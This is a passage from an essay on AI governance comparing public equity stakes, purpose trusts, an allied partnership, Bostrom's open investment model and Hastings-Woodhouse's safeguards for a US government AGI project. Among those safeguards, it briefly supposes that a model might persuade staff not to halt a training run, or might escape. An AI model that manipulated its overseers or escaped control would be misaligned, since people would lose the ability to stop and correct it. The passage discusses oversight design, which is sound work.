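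The idea came from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. The Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms* (2026) quotes their view that the tax should be high enough to give the public an adequate "voice in corporate decisions". A director representing the fund could see internal documents and ask why a company had skipped a test, which no member of the public can do now. This would partly answer Mulgan's complaint that customers have no voice.

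It is less clear who would question the director. The public would own the shares, but an official would vote them and might answer only to the president. The Trump administration already holds stakes of this kind. It converted federal grants into a stake of roughly 10% in the chip maker Intel and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the holding gives the public very little voice. At US Steel, the government has a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants without having to justify the veto to anyone. Norway's national wealth fund is a better model because it answers to parliament and publishes how it will vote five days before each company's annual meeting.

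A large public stake would also give the state a reason to regulate the companies less strictly. If millions of households received a dividend from AI profits, a regulator who delayed a new model would reduce their income.

Peter Dorman, in Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), prefers to put AI under several purpose trusts, each of which must serve a stated aim. Different trusts could have different aims, so no single official would control them all. But a purpose trust normally has no beneficiaries who can sue, so someone else has to make the trustees keep to the purpose. OpenAI's experience suggests that this would fall to an attorney general with a lot of other work.

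#### An allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train the largest models together with companies, at shared sites with strict security. They would begin with a pilot, expand it if it went well, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Countries would join partly to get access to advanced chips. Belfield argues that this arrangement could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project led by one country or by large technology companies.

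A partnership would add forums. If American officials wanted to use the models to spy on their own citizens, Canadian or British officials, who would not depend on the president for their jobs, might find out and object. The partnership might be a big improvement for people in the smaller countries, because a minister from their own government would have a say in decisions.

Joint projects between governments make it easy for each partner to blame another. A British minister could tell parliament that the Americans had insisted on a decision, and parliament would have no way to question the Americans. Governments also often protect joint organisations from national courts, as European governments did for CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. A partnership that followed that example would be harder to sue than a company or a federal agency.

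#### Open global investment

Bostrom would leave AGI to one or more companies whose shares anyone in the world could buy, with the government setting the safety rules. He opposes nationalisation partly on grounds of fairness, because about 4.2 per cent of the world's people live in the United States and an American state project would exclude everyone else from both ownership and influence.

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare open investment in a project with equal ownership by a limited group. The coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everybody has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If 4.2 per cent of people share the project equally and the rest have nothing, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates the figure for share ownership worldwide at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which would make open investment slightly more equal.

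The calculation is correct, but it equates owning shares with having a vote. A poor American's vote formally counts as much as a billionaire's, while by Bostrom's figures the richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares. Most people outside the United States own no shares at all. He hopes pension funds, charities and governments will buy shares for people who cannot afford them.

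His main claim about accountability is that open investment creates "a kind of dual veto", in which the government could stop a company from releasing a dangerous system and the company could refuse to build something for the government. This is a useful protection, but two bodies that can block each other do not necessarily have to explain themselves to anyone else. The dispute over Claude also showed that the government can make it expensive for a company to use its veto.

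Bostrom anticipates the danger and wants to make it difficult for any government to seize the company. The United States would promise not to nationalise it or single it out for punitive taxes, and some of its data centres would be abroad. Several countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would stop unless enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. The US government could still regulate the company and halt the development of more advanced models until the company met the government's safety standards. But these protections would also limit what Congress could do to a company that behaved badly, and a foreign government with a key would not answer to American voters.

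Anthropic's listing is close to a partial trial of Bostrom's open investment model. People in many countries can now buy its shares, but the founders still hold most of the votes. Bostrom's example would also let founders keep control, through special shares that carry a thousand votes each. Open investment can therefore spread profits widely while leaving control with the founders.

### Multiple accountabilities disorder

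All these arrangements would make AI developers answer to more people, who might want incompatible things. Koppell's study of ICANN shows how that can go wrong. He found that people use "accountability" in at least five senses, each suggesting a different test of an organisation.

- **Transparency:** did it reveal the facts about its performance?
- **Liability:** did it face consequences?
- **Controllability:** did it do what its principal wanted?
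- **Responsibility:** did it follow the rules?
- **Responsiveness:** did it meet the needs or demands of the people it serves?

In 1998 the US Department of Commerce asked ICANN, a non-profit company in California, to take over coordinating internet names, such as those ending in .com. The department wanted it to carry out American policy, and expected it to reach decisions by consensus among engineers, businesses and users. Trademark owners wanted strict rules about who could register a name, people who sold names wanted more of them to sell, and other governments objected that one country's ministry was in charge.

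In 2000 ICANN tried to become more responsive by letting internet users around the world elect five of its directors online. One winner, Karl Auerbach, was a persistent critic of ICANN. When it put conditions on his access to its records, he sued and won. By then ICANN had decided to drop the elections, and from 2002 it chose most directors through a committee and its specialist groups. This change made ICANN easier to run but gave its critics a new reason to call it unaccountable.

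Koppell observed that an organisation held to several ideas of accountability may swing from one to another instead of attempting all of them at once. More oversight of the same kind does not help in either case. The overseers have to agree on which tests matter most and who decides when the tests conflict.

Bostrom's company would be at serious risk of facing conflicting demands. Bostrom thinks it quite possible that the US government would order the company to stop selling its best model abroad. If the company obeyed, it would be controllable, but foreign shareholders would lose money and any promise in its charter to benefit humanity would mean less. If it refused, it would break the law. Belfield's partnership would face similar conflicts whenever its members disagreed. A state project under one president would face the fewest conflicts, mainly because so few people could make demands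 of it.

### Safeguards for a single state project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards to make a centralised US government AGI project less dangerous if it happens, but takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. Most of the safeguards would require someone on the project to answer a question that nobody on a wartime project had to answer.

| Safeguard | What it involves | Accountability gap it would narrow |
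|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Regular reports on dangerous capabilities, urgent alerts, a protected way to object | Leaders who do not hear of a danger, and staff who have nobody to tell |
| Pause rules | Staff can stop a training run, and continuing requires evidence of safety | Managers who never have to justify carrying on |
| Board | Civilian experts can refuse a training run or an internal use | Internal decisions that nobody outside management can stop |
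| Audit and risk monitoring | A special inspector general, and a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe | General auditors who know too little about AI |
| Geopolitics division | Plans for foreign threats, stolen models and power grabs within the project | Little, since it mainly advises the leadership |
| Verification project | Ways to check whether countries are keeping to an agreement on AI | Other governments' inability to check what the project is doing |
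| Limits on automated research | The board decides what AI systems may do and how closely people must supervise them | Decisions by AI systems that no person has to answer for |

The pause rules are the most detailed. Any member of the technical staff could ask a designated colleague to immediately stop a training run. Senior staff would take turns in this role and would have no contact with the model while serving, so that it could not persuade them not to stop the run. Staff would have to justify a longer pause to increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision.

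The project would also need permission from a supermajority of the board before the main training began, after it ended, before staff used the model, and before anyone gave it access to more data or systems. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that going ahead is safe enough. A safety case would have put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to launch Challenger, rather than, in effect, on the engineers who were worried about the launch.

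Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody yet knows how to make a full safety case for models much more capable than today's. The project would therefore probably have to stop at some point, perhaps for a long time, which would test whether the board could refuse a president worried about China.

Her proposal for dissenters draws on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where three people, preferably from outside the employee's chain of command, review a technical objection. On the AGI project, a representative could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous, and the objector could appeal. Franck and his colleagues had no such process in 1945. But the reviewers would still belong to the project, so a scientist who thought the whole project was a mistake would probably get little more than a hearing.

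An act of Congress would give the board its powers. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to be stronger than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose recommendations the energy secretary can reject. She wrote before *Trump v. Slaughter*, and a president who disliked one of the board's refusals could now probably replace its members. Congress could still require a supermajority and expert qualifications. It could also require the board to report each refusal to it immediately, which would at least make a dismissal hard to hide.

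The board would rule only on whether training or using a model was technically safe. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves decisions about strategy to others because she does not want a few experts to control foreign policy. She also excludes the danger of concentrated power from her proposals' scope. The board could therefore stop a model that might escape but would have no say over a model that worked perfectly and helped the president spy on his opponents.
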